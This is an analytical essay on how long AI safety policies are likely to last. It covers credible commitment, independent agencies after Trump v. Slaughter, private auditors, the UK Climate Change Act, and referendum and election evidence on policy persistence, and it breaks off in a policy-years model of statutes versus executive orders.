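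Judging by these records, the choice between Vance and Hawley could matter as much for AI safety as the choice between the parties. But records are only a rough guide to what candidates would do in office, since Trump and Burnham changed course on AI after taking power.

### Whether the engagement will last

Organised campaigns on AI will almost certainly continue in the United States until 2028. Gage reports that all the main groups plan to stay active, and Leading the Future still has money to spend. Continued campaigning for safety rules is less certain, because much of the money comes from a company that the rules would regulate. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Sledge notes that the company barred its donations from being spent on elections. If Anthropic came to see strict rules as a threat to its business, the campaign for them would lose a large source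 of money just when it needed to oppose the company.

Unions look like a more durable source of support. They have paying members, local branches and their own reasons to watch AI companies under any government. However, their first concern is jobs, so they might accept a law that protected workers but did little about dangerous models. Safety campaigners would still need their own organisation to defend testing and release rules once the public had lost interest.

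British campaigning has a narrower base, having concentrated on members of parliament, many of whom could lose their seats at the next general election. ControlAI would then have to persuade their successors. No large group of British voters yet seems ready to vote against a government for ignoring the issue.

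## Institutions designed to outlast governments

Campaigners have to persuade each new government. An alternative is to give decisions to an institution that a new government cannot easily control, as many countries have done with interest rates. Such institutions have a mixed record. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court largely ruled out one popular design for an AI institution, the independent regulatory commission.

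### The problem of credible commitment

A government's commitment is credible if people expect the government to keep it even after it has a reason not to. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a well-informed government can lack credibility even if its goals never change. For example, a government might want nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and announce that it will not pay for dams there. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is the best choice. People foresee this and build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have avoided the problem.

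Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment u depends on the gap between the inflation people expect, xᵉ, and actual inflation, x:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u* is the normal rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant, so surprise inflation lowers unemployment. Suppose the government wants to minimize x² + cu, where c is the weight it puts on unemployment. Its best choice is x = cλ/2, whatever inflation people expect. If c is 8 and λ is 0.5, that is 2% inflation. People work this out and expect 2%, so unemployment stays at u*. A government that could not break a promise of zero inflation would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

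AI companies also have to decide whether to prepare for safety rules that a later government might cancel. Suppose a developer can build a testing team now for $30 million, or in a rush for $100 million once a law takes effect. Building it now makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the law has more than a 30% chance of surviving until then. If most developers expect a new government to cancel the law, few will prepare. Compliance will look expensive when the deadline comes, which gives even a sympathetic government a reason to postpone the law.

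When the government changes, the new one may have different goals, a difficulty that Kydland and Prescott's examples leave out. A government can more easily justify restricting its own future choices than those of a successor whom voters elected to do something else.

### Five common protections

Governments that want an institution to last usually combine several protections, since each deals with a different threat.

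| Protection | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | A leader who gives officials orders or dismisses them for an unwelcome decision | The legislature can change the law, and courts can strike it down |
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new leader who replaces everyone at once | A leader can leave seats empty |
| Separate funding | Budget cuts used as punishment | The legislature can take the funding source away |
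| Statutory duty to report | A leader who hides bad news | The government can ignore the report |
| Cross-party appointment | One party taking over the institution | Members can deadlock, or belong to the other party in name only |

The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, had cross-party appointment but not separate funding.

### Central banks

The US Federal Reserve has most of these protections. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years, so a president normally fills only two seats in four years. Congress does not control the Fed's budget. A president can dismiss a governor only "for cause", such as serious misconduct.

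Britain's Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates from 1997, and every government since has kept the arrangement. Ministers still choose the inflation target, and the Bank decides how to meet it.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without slower growth or higher unemployment. This fits Kydland and Prescott's argument. But the economist Adam Posen objected that independence may not be the cause. He argued that countries whose financial industry strongly opposes inflation tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks. If Posen is right, copying the legal independence of central banks would achieve little without similar political support.

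Earlier American central banks fit his point. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, regretted it and created a second bank in 1816. Private stockholders chose 20 of the second bank's 25 directors, and its independence turned President Andrew Jackson against it. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter, and voters re-elected him. Congress did not create another central bank for about 80 years. The second bank was vulnerable largely because its charter had an expiry date, so Jackson needed only to block a renewal.

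AI safety institutions would also lack the protection that bond markets give central banks. If investors think a president is taking control of interest rates, they can demand higher returns on government debt within hours. No market reacts that quickly when a government weakens its tests of AI models.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying their service was inconsistent with his priorities. A statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

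In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. It classified three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court. A strong AI regulator would probably need all three powers.

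The court ruled five to four that same day that Trump could not for now remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud but had not given her a proper chance to respond. The majority upheld the governors' protection because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the first two national banks. A new AI agency would have no such history. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a president who establishes cause more carefully could still dismiss a governor.

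Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that an independent federal AI agency is no longer an option. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an "independent oversight body," and industry leaders endorsed the idea. The ruling affects the main bills of late 2026 less, because the president would control their regulator anyway.

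Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* argues instead that little has changed, since presidents could already steer commissions by choosing their members and chairs. That is fair over a full presidential term, but commissioners' staggered terms used to delay a president's control, whereas a president can now remove opponents on the first day.

Congress still has some tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate confirmation, procedural rules, quorum requirements and supermajority votes. Party limits also remain at the FTC, where no more than three of the five seats can go to one party, according to *Same as the Old Boss* by the law firm Weil.

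These rules could work together. Suppose an AI commission had the same party limit and needed four votes to loosen a safety standard. The president's three party colleagues could not loosen it, and dismissing the other two members would still leave only three votes. The president could look for a nominal member of the other party who shared the president's views, but the Senate would have to confirm that person. The four-vote rule should apply only to loosening, because if enforcement also needed four votes, a president could stop it by leaving seats empty.

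The court also left open whether Congress can protect the heads of bodies that only investigate and inform. An institute that tested models and published the results, but could not punish anyone, might qualify. National Law Review warns that the court's broad reasoning appears to leave little room for such protection.

### Private auditors as a substitute

Wilf-Townsend suggests giving part of the work to private auditors, ultimately supervised by a federal agency. A president could not dismiss an auditor's director by letter, and long contracts or licences could make the auditor's role harder to end. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

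The main danger, which Wilf-Townsend also describes, is that auditors may favor the companies that choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by factories systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI law that lets developers choose and pay their auditors could therefore produce falsely reassuring reports for many years, under any government.

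Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, proposes that accredited private testers, working with CAISI, measure what models can do, and that elected politicians decide how to respond. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such testers, so he has a stake in the idea. Separating the two jobs would make it harder for a government to hide an inconvenient result, because states, Congress and the public could all see it. But a president could still ignore the result or act before there was one. In June 2026 the administration forced two of Anthropic's models out of public access without publishing its evidence.

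### The UK Climate Change Act

Britain's constitution allows independent regulators but cannot protect them from a later Parliament. The Climate Change Act 2008 shows how far a statute can go despite this. It set an emissions target for 2050 and required the government to set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years in advance. It also created the Climate Change Committee, which advises on the limits and reports on progress every year. Ministers must give Parliament a response to each report.

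The UK's Climate Change Committee cannot order anyone to cut emissions. The Climate Change Act works mainly by making the government's failures public and giving campaigners grounds to sue. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the act's emissions limits were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones.

The act has outlasted seven changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party, partly because the parties agreed on it. The Conservatives supported the bill in opposition, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. That agreement has since ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) disputed this decision point by point in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*.

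The House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) attributes the breakdown to a jump in gas prices and the cost of living. It argues that people blamed the move to clean energy for a crisis that dependence on fossil fuels had caused. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a Conservative MP's 2 September proposal for a repeal bill. According to Bright's *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (2026), a hostile newsletter, by December the party was requiring its candidates to commit to scrapping the 2050 target.

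The Climate Change Committee has kept working through all this, because its duties did not depend on ministers welcoming its advice. It reported in June that the government was not cutting emissions fast enough, and MPs questioned its chief executive in September, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). But a Conservative majority could abolish the Climate Change Committee with one act. The statute seems to have protected climate policy well from governments that neglected it or found it inconvenient, though it may not protect the policy from a party that campaigns on repeal.

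### Commissioners for future generations

Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could comment on bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a vote. Some members thought the office interfered too much, and when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another.

Hungary's commissioner for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and go to court over environmental damage. A new government won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which from 2012 merged several commissioners into one office and reduced this commissioner to a deputy.

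The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, take the Hungarian and Israeli cases as a sign that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are still too partisan to survive an election. Two cases are little evidence for that. Hungary's change was part of a general reorganisation, and the Israeli office ended because parliament left a post empty, which could also happen to a body with weaker powers.

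Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner serves for seven years and can review how public bodies take account of long-term needs. Those bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner cannot block their decisions. The office's survival fits the idea that modest powers help such an office last. However, Labour created the office and led the Welsh government throughout the office's first ten years, so the commissioner had not faced the kind of change in government that ended the Hungarian office.

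### Reforms that create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik looked beyond legal protections and followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He found that passing a reform does little to ensure that it lasts. In his account, reforms last if they break up the alliances behind the previous policy, and if businesses and other groups make investments that depend on the new one.

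Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978, a federal board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then removed these controls, and the board was abolished at the end of 1984. By then, airlines had rebuilt their networks around large hub airports and new companies had entered the market. Restoring the controls would have wrecked those investments, and the agency that had run them no longer existed.

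The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks and used the money to lower rates, cutting the top rate on personal income from 50% to 28%, but the reform eroded. Its benefits were spread over millions of taxpayers, few of whom organised to defend it. The congressional committees that had handed out the old tax breaks kept their power to create new ones. Congress raised the top rate to 39.6% by 1993 and went on adding breaks.

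Foster's model of executive orders relies on a similar mechanism, but Patashnik adds the removal of old institutions. A safety law would be harder to reverse if developers had built their release schedules, insurance and contracts around its tests. Insurers might refuse to cover an untested model even after a new government stopped requiring tests. A law that required only an annual document would change little about how companies work, and they could stop writing it the next year.

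### John and MacAskill's proposals

John and MacAskill ask how governments could give more weight to people who will live centuries from now. They attribute short-term thinking to three kinds of cause: politicians know too little about the future, care too little about it, or work in institutions that punish them for acting on it. Elections every few years are the best-known example of the last. They propose four reforms:

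1. Research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends and on what policies are likely to do. They would set their own agenda, and professional associations rather than politicians might choose the researchers.
2. A futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's.
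3. Posterity impact assessments would require legislators to publish the expected long-term effects of a bill and plans to reduce any harm.
4. An upper house of the legislature would represent only future generations, and bills would need its consent.

They think governments could adopt the first three now, partly because advisory bodies are more likely to survive a change of government. Their main American example, the Office of Technology Assessment, does not support this. They praise the office, and 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey found it useful or very useful, but a new congressional majority closed it five years later.

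A citizens' assembly for future generations has a better precedent in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which was set up in 2016 and led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Members chosen at random also don't have to worry about re-election. But the Irish assembly spoke for living citizens, who could then vote on its advice, whereas nobody can check whether an assembly has understood what people in 2300 would want.

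John and MacAskill acknowledge that the upper house is the most speculative proposal. They suggest setting its members' pensions decades later, based on how well their decisions turned out. This would reward foresight only if the later judges were fair and later governments honoured the pension promise, which is itself a problem of credible commitment.

### Democratic control and outdated rules

An institution that can resist a bad government can also resist a good one. In *Slaughter*, the majority argued that voters need to know whom to blame for a decision and must be able to remove that person. It added that a commission protected from the president is still subject to politics, because Congress often gains the influence the president loses.

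Kydland and Prescott's partial reply is that a majority may want to limit its own power because people behave differently when they trust the limits. For example, if workers control a government but cannot seize savings, others save more and wages rise. This reasoning justifies a majority in limiting itself, but it is less convincing when a Congress elected in 2026 limits voters in 2040 who disagree with it and know much more about AI. Supporters of entrenchment can answer that those voters could relax an excessive rule but could not undo a catastrophe. That argument is strongest for testing and disclosure requirements, which leave later governments free to decide, and weakest for a permanent ban.

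Fixed rules also go out of date. American rules have mostly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 10²³ in 2033. A law with the old threshold would not cover the newer model, but by then it might cover hundreds of harmless ones.

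The best answer to both objections is to protect the institution and its duties but leave technical thresholds adjustable, as the Climate Change Act does. Ministers can change the 2050 target if the science or international policy has changed significantly, but they must first get the committee's advice, explain any departure from it and win a vote in Parliament. In 2019 the government used this procedure to raise the target from an 80% cut to net zero, without a new act. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the act's computing threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

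A hostile government could raise an adjustable threshold until it covered no models, leaving the institution with nothing to test. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules might take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. An AI law could apply such a delay only to raising the threshold and let the regulator lower it at once. Companies would have less certainty about new duties, but a president who wanted weaker rules would have to wait until halfway through the term for them to take effect.

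UK AISI has no legal powers. A law could give it a duty to test frontier models and report to Parliament every year, a right of access to the models, and a budget set for several years. Ministers would still decide what to do about a dangerous model, and could change the definition of a frontier model after publishing the institute's advice. A later majority could end the tests, but it would have to repeal the law in a public vote rather than let them lapse.

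## How long policy choices last

Suppose a law stays in force for 40 years, but the legislature would have passed the same law three years later anyway. The original decision then made a difference for only three years. Figures on how long policies survive, such as the finding that presidents had never revoked about 75% of executive orders, don't account for this. Campaigners need to know a policy's counterfactual persistence, which is how much an earlier decision, compared with the opposite decision, affects whether the policy is in force years later.

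The economist Zach Freitas-Groff gives the example of Oregon, which has an income tax, and neighbouring Washington, which long had none. The difference seems to stem from choices made almost a century ago. Oregon introduced its tax around 1930. Washington's voters approved one in 1932, but the state's supreme court struck it down the next year. The gap began to close only in March 2026, when Washington's legislature approved a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million, according to the research group ITEP. Still, comparing two states can't show how much the old decisions mattered. Washington's voters later rejected an income tax several times, so they may simply have been less in favour of one than Oregon's voters were.

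### Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses

To estimate how long the effect of a vote lasts, economists compare proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. Comparing all proposals that passed with all that failed would not work, because popular proposals are more likely to pass and, if they fail, more likely to pass later. Suppose a proposal needs 50% and gets 50.4% in one state and 49.6% in another. Voters in the two states evidently have similar views, and bad weather in one city could have changed either result, but only one state gets the law. Across hundreds of such votes, other differences between narrow winners and narrow losers should roughly cancel out, so a lasting gap between them must come mostly from the result itself.

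Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Let v be the share of votes in favour, and let Yₜ be 1 if the policy is in force t years later and 0 if it isn't. Researchers fit one line or curve to the proposals that failed and another to those that passed, and measure the gap between them at the threshold:

effect after t years = (average Yₜ just above v = 50%) − (average Yₜ just below v = 50%)

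The method assumes that only the election result changes abruptly at the threshold for winning. That would be false if one side could reliably secure narrow wins, and incumbents do seem to win more than their share of the closest US House races. Researchers therefore check whether narrow winners and losers already differed before the vote.

Even a sound estimate from close votes may not apply to lopsided ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) covers local votes on school spending, where narrow approvals raised house prices. According to the paper, places with decisive results may differ from places with close votes, so the effect there could differ in size and even direction.

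### What happened after 800 close referendums

Freitas-Groff applied this design to more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendum since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

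Right after the vote, the share of winning policies in force is 100 percentage points higher than the share of losing ones. This gap shrinks to about 40 points over the century because states repeal about 20 in every 100 winners and adopt about 40 in every 100 losers. Late adoption therefore removes about twice as much of the effect as repeal does. Almost 80% of the winners survive, so looking only at them would overestimate the effect of the vote by a factor of two.

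Most of the decline in a vote's effect happens early. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years, so it falls from 100 points to 50 in the first half-century. That is a hazard rate of about 1.4% a year, where the hazard is the rate at which the effect disappears, not the rate of repeal. In the second half-century the effect falls only to 40 points, or about 0.4% a year. Nobody can yet test forecasts for 200 years, but the effect would still be about 26 points if that lower rate continued, and only 16 points (40% of 40%) if it shrank by the same proportion in the second century as in the first.

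The early fall makes sense, because losing campaigns often try again soon. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied referendums on land conservation. Municipalities that narrowly rejected one went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average than those that narrowly approved one, and passed about 0.28 more. Campaigners who tried again did not systematically revise their approach, although voters seemed to respond well when they did.

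New attempts to pass a policy after a narrow loss also make the 40-point figure harder to interpret. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that a comparison made years after a close vote also picks up the effects of later votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win makes a policy 60 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later than a loss after which nobody tries again. If 30% of narrow losers pass soon afterwards, with the same lasting effect, the comparison would show only 60 − 0.3 × 60 = 42 points.

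Freitas-Groff corrects for this using a method from Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein (2010), and estimates that a successful campaign raises the chance of a policy being in force by around 60 percentage points. The correction assumes that a win on the fifth attempt has the same lasting effect as a win on the first, which he concedes is fairly strong. He is more confident that a campaign for a policy nobody else is pursuing matters more than the final push for one whose supporters would have tried again.

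Organisations that assess policy campaigns have typically assumed that success brings a policy forward by around five years. Freitas-Groff's estimates imply that success adds at least 100 years in force on average. He has said he could see using 50 to 100 years instead, still at least ten times the usual assumption, to allow for policies that stop mattering or have loose substitutes.

### Why old decisions last

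A policy's impact did not predict how long the effect of the vote would last, whether measured by Freitas-Groff's ratings on a five-point scale or by official forecasts of the policy's effect on public finances. This suggests that the policies did not last simply because they were too trivial for anyone to repeal. The results were similar across topics and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often remove such policies from the books.

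Zach Freitas-Groff's explanation is that salience (how much attention the public and politicians give an issue) declines after the vote. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then tends to return to normal. Few people bother to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed, even if most voters would now prefer it. Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation, describes a game-theoretic model based on the idea that political interest varies over time.

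A simpler calculation shows how the idea could produce his figures. Suppose that 40% of questions never come up again in the following century. The other 60% do, and the policy then wins two times out of three, regardless of the earlier result. After 100 years, 40% + 60% × 2/3 = 80% of the policies that originally won are in force, compared with 60% × 2/3 = 40% of those that lost. The 40-point gap comes entirely from the questions that never came up again.

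If Freitas-Groff is right, the effect of a vote should fade faster when a policy keeps attracting attention. He did find somewhat less persistence for policies that had more news coverage before the election campaign and for those that directly affected more people.

He found no evidence that people change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build their own support over time. This is hard to reconcile with Foster's and Patashnik's accounts, in which policies last because they strengthen their defenders. All three may be right, but about different kinds of policy. The tax reform that Patashnik studied took money from organised groups that had good reason to try to win it back, whereas the typical referendum question may have no determined opponents five years later.

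Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. Caughey and Warshaw (2022) are more optimistic, arguing in *Dynamic Democracy* that state policy as a whole slowly adapts to public opinion over the long term. Both can be true, because a state's policies can follow opinion overall while many individual policies remain unchanged since an old vote.

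### Clear majorities and Congress

Close referendums can't represent the many important laws that pass by wide margins. Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55% support and found that the effect of passing them was about 25% smaller after a century, because popular policies were more likely to pass eventually anyway. Applying that reduction to his main estimate would lower it from about 40 percentage points to about 30.

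He also collected smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries, covering shorter periods, and found a broadly similar pattern. But in his case studies of Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. When legislators can make a policy weaker or stronger, an early defeat may affect how strong the policy ends up more than whether it passes.

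California enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The veto still made a difference, because SB 53 left out the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required. A study that checked only whether California had a frontier AI law in 2026 would miss this effect.

### How much one close election changes

Elections affect policy less directly than referendums, because voters choose who will make the decisions. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) contrasted two views of how elections shape policy. In one, competition for votes pushes both candidates towards the centre, so it matters little who wins. In the other, candidates cannot make believable promises to moderate, so voters can only choose between two fixed programmes.

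The evidence from Congress favours the second view. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (Fowler and Hall, 2015) compares districts that narrowly elected a Republican with those that narrowly elected a Democrat between 1946 and 2010. The Republicans were 39.1 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote on a bill, and in the Senate the difference was 42.6 points.

These differences lasted for more than a decade in the House and more than two decades in the Senate. A Senate election still changed how a state's senators voted by 8.4 points fifteen two-year sessions later. In the House the effect faded faster:

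| House terms after the close election | Effect on the same party winning the seat | Effect on how the member votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 points | 39.1 points |
| 1 | 49 points | 16.7 points |
| 2 | 34 points | 11.1 points |
| 3 | 24 points | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 9 points | 2.8 points |

The two effects shrink at nearly the same rate, so members do not gradually move towards their district's opinions. The seat also stays with the winning party longer than a constant advantage for incumbents would predict. If each election depended only on the one before, the effect two elections later would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 24 points, but Fowler and Hall found 34.

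They attribute the persistence to individual politicians who keep running. The effect disappears much faster in state legislatures with term limits. In the House, it lasts longer after races without an incumbent, where the candidates tend to be younger. The long-term effects seem to have declined somewhat in recent years, so a narrow win in 2026 may matter for less time than these averages.

### How much party control changes policy

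Large differences in how politicians vote can produce small differences in policy. In *Incremental Democracy* (2017), Caughey, Warshaw and Xu used nearly 150 state policies to score how liberal each state's policies were each year from 1936 to 2014. They compared states that narrowly elected Democratic governors or legislatures with those that narrowly elected Republicans. They also followed the same states over time, controlling for national trends and each state's recent policies.

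Around 2010, having a Democratic governor rather than a Republican one raised the share of policies on which a state took the liberal option by about half a percentage point, or less than a quarter of one policy out of the 45 yes-or-no policies the study could track that year. It also raised welfare payments by $1 to $2 a month per family. A Democratic majority in one chamber had an effect of similar size. Even a complete change of party control moved a state's policies by a tenth of the typical difference between states.

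The effects also did not grow over a term. A governor's effect was about the same after four years as after one, and the effect of narrowly winning the lower chamber disappeared by the fourth year. Caughey and colleagues suggest that voters may react to a new governor by strengthening the other party in the legislature. Compromise and a bias towards the status quo would also help explain why party matters so much less for policy than for voting records.

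However, the effect of party control on policy has roughly doubled in recent decades, most of all where the parties are furthest apart. When Ohio's Democrats took full control in 1948, they passed no major new liberal policies in two years. After North Carolina's Republicans took full control in 2012, they quickly cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened restrictions on abortion. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, found a similar change in a separate collection of 602 state policies. Since 1990, a state's political leaning has predicted whether it will introduce partisan laws.

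An average over many policies can also hide a decisive effect on one of them. A governor who decided the outcome of one policy out of 150 and had no effect on the rest would change the average by only two-thirds of a percentage point. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 would barely change such an average, but it determined what the first American law on frontier models required.

### What carries over to AI safety policy

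The referendum results apply best to AI safety rules that are part of a statute and attract little attention once they pass, such as a duty to report incidents. Reopening such a rule takes effort, and most legislators will have other priorities. The same inertia would also keep in place a weak federal law, or one that overrode stronger state laws. It can make a defeat long-lasting too, since about 60% of the policies that narrowly failed were not in force a century later.

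Lack of public interest protects executive orders less, since a new president's staff may look for orders to revoke, and revoking one takes no campaign or vote. An order's effect also depends on what the next president would have done without it. Trump's June 2026 review built on the early access that Biden's officials had negotiated in 2024, but after Mythos he might well have asked for access anyway. In that case, the earlier agreements gained the government less than two years of testing and some practical experience.

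Freitas-Groff's explanation also depends on attention fading, whereas AI is attracting more attention. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* examined seven questions about immigration and health care in American states and found that the gap between state policy and majority opinion narrowed somewhat between 2008 and 2014, as these issues became more prominent. Growing attention could help AI safety, since most people want rules for AI, but it also means that legislators will reopen old decisions more often.

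How long a decision's effect lasts depends heavily on how often politicians reopen the question. In the simple calculation above, 40% of questions stay closed for a century, which implies that politicians reopen about 0.9% of the remaining ones each year. If they reopened 10% a year, the effect of the original decision would fall to about 35 points within a decade. Even then, the technical details of an AI law might get little attention while the public argued about AI in general, so an obscure testing standard could outlast a well-known ban.

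The estimates for elections need more caution because Fowler and Hall measured liberal and conservative voting, and the parties in Congress are still close on AI safety. So a narrow Democratic win in a House race will probably change votes on AI safety by much less than 39 points. The member's own views could matter more than the party, and a study that compares only parties would miss that. Almost all of this evidence also comes from the United States, and old decisions may have less influence in Britain, where a majority government can easily reopen them.

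Freitas-Groff suggests that changes in technology may limit the effect of policies more than politics does. He counts a policy as persistent if some version of it is still in force, whether or not it still achieves anything. A duty to report training runs above a fixed computing threshold could therefore count as persistent in 2126, even if the threshold became outdated by 2035. A duty to report serious incidents would probably stay effective longer, since it does not depend on how developers build their models.

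## Estimating the effect of a change of government over decades

The long-run effect of a change of government on a policy depends on how much it changes the policy's chance of adoption, how long the policy then makes a difference, and how much good it does each year. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate:

V = Δp × Y × v

Here Δp is the change in the probability of adoption, Y is the expected number of policy-years that adoption adds, and v is the value of each policy-year. A policy-year is a year in which a policy is in force that otherwise would not have been, so a law that lasts 40 years but would have passed three years later anyway adds only three.

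*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a more general version that applies to anything of value that an event might prolong. It multiplies the thing's significance (the value of each extra year), persistence (how long it lasts) and contingency (the share of that time that depends on the event). The 40-year law has a persistence of 40 years and a contingency of 3/40, which again gives three policy-years.

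### A statute and an executive order compared

The figures in this comparison are illustrative, except for the statute's half-life. Close state referendums suggest that the effect of passing a law has a half-life of about 50 years. It then fades at a rate of λ = ln 2 / 50, or about 1.4% a year, and the expected number of policy-years is

Y = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ ≈ 72

Half of these 72 policy-years come after the first half-century.

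Now suppose that a president signs an executive order two years before an inauguration, and that there is a 40% chance of revocation at the start of each four-year term. The order lasts two years for certain. It has a 60% chance of lasting through the next term, a 36% chance of lasting through the one after that, and so on:

Y = 2 + 4 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 2 + 4 × 0.6/0.4 = 8

The 40% could represent a 50% chance that the other party wins and an 80% chance that it then revokes the order. An 80% chance of revocation is high for executive orders in general but reasonable for one that divides the parties, like the rule on union notices that each new party in the White House reversed.

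The comparison overstates the order's effect, because it assumes the policy would not have been in force in any of those years without the order. If the presidents who kept the order would all have issued it themselves, only the first two years would count.

Suppose a change of government raises the chance of adoption from 10% to 40%. Then Δp is 0.3, and the change adds about 22 expected policy-years if the policy is the statute and 2.4 if it is the order.

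The same formula can help campaigners decide when to work on a bill. If a campaign would raise the bill's chance of passing from 10% to 12% under a hostile government and from 40% to 50% under a friendly one, the same work achieves five times as much after the change. In MacAskill and colleagues' terms, the bill has become more tractable, although the value of passing it is the same.

### What AI progress does to durable law

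AI may change so much that a policy stops being useful while it is still in force. Let g be the yearly rate at which this happens. The statute then yields

Y = 1/(λ + g)

and the order yields

Y = (1 − e^(−2g))/g + 0.6e^(−2g) × (1 − e^(−4g)) / [g × (1 − 0.6e^(−4g))]

The first term covers the two years before the inauguration and the second covers all later terms.

If policies become obsolete at a rate g of 10% a year, the statute yields about 8.8 policy-years and the order 4.5. The statute therefore yields about twice as many policy-years as the order, compared with nine times as many without obsolescence. Obsolescence reduces the statute's total more because 87% of its original 72 policy-years came after the first decade, by which time AI progress will probably have made it obsolete. With a Δp of 0.3, the change of government is worth 2.6 policy-years for the statute and 1.4 for the order.

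Obsolescence can reverse a campaigner's priorities, because a new president usually raises an order's chance of adoption more than a statute's. Suppose a change of president raises the order's chance from 5% to 80% and the statute's from 5% to 15%. Without obsolescence, the statute is slightly ahead, with 0.1 × 72 = 7.2 policy-years against 0.75 × 8 = 6 for the order. With an annual obsolescence rate (g) of 10%, the order is well ahead, with 3.4 policy-years against 0.9.

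Obsolescence also makes a delayed statute less valuable. Without obsolescence, a statute that passes four years late still yields 72 policy-years. With a g of 10%, the same delay reduces its yield from 8.8 to 5.9. On these figures, a guaranteed statute in six years is slightly better than a guaranteed order now, but a guaranteed statute in seven years is worse.

Some people at leading AI companies expect much faster change. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Digg reported in November 2026 that his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

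To see how much such forecasts could matter, suppose that AGI's arrival makes both policies useless at once. If Hassabis's forecast means an even chance of AGI within two and a half years, g is ln 2 / 2.5, or about 0.28. Legg's estimate implies a 65% chance within about 1.1 years, so g is −ln(0.35) / 1.1, or about 0.95. Because g is a continuous rate, 0.95 means about a 61% chance in a year.

| Assumption about obsolescence | g | Policy-years from the statute | Policy-years from the order |
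|---|---|---|---|
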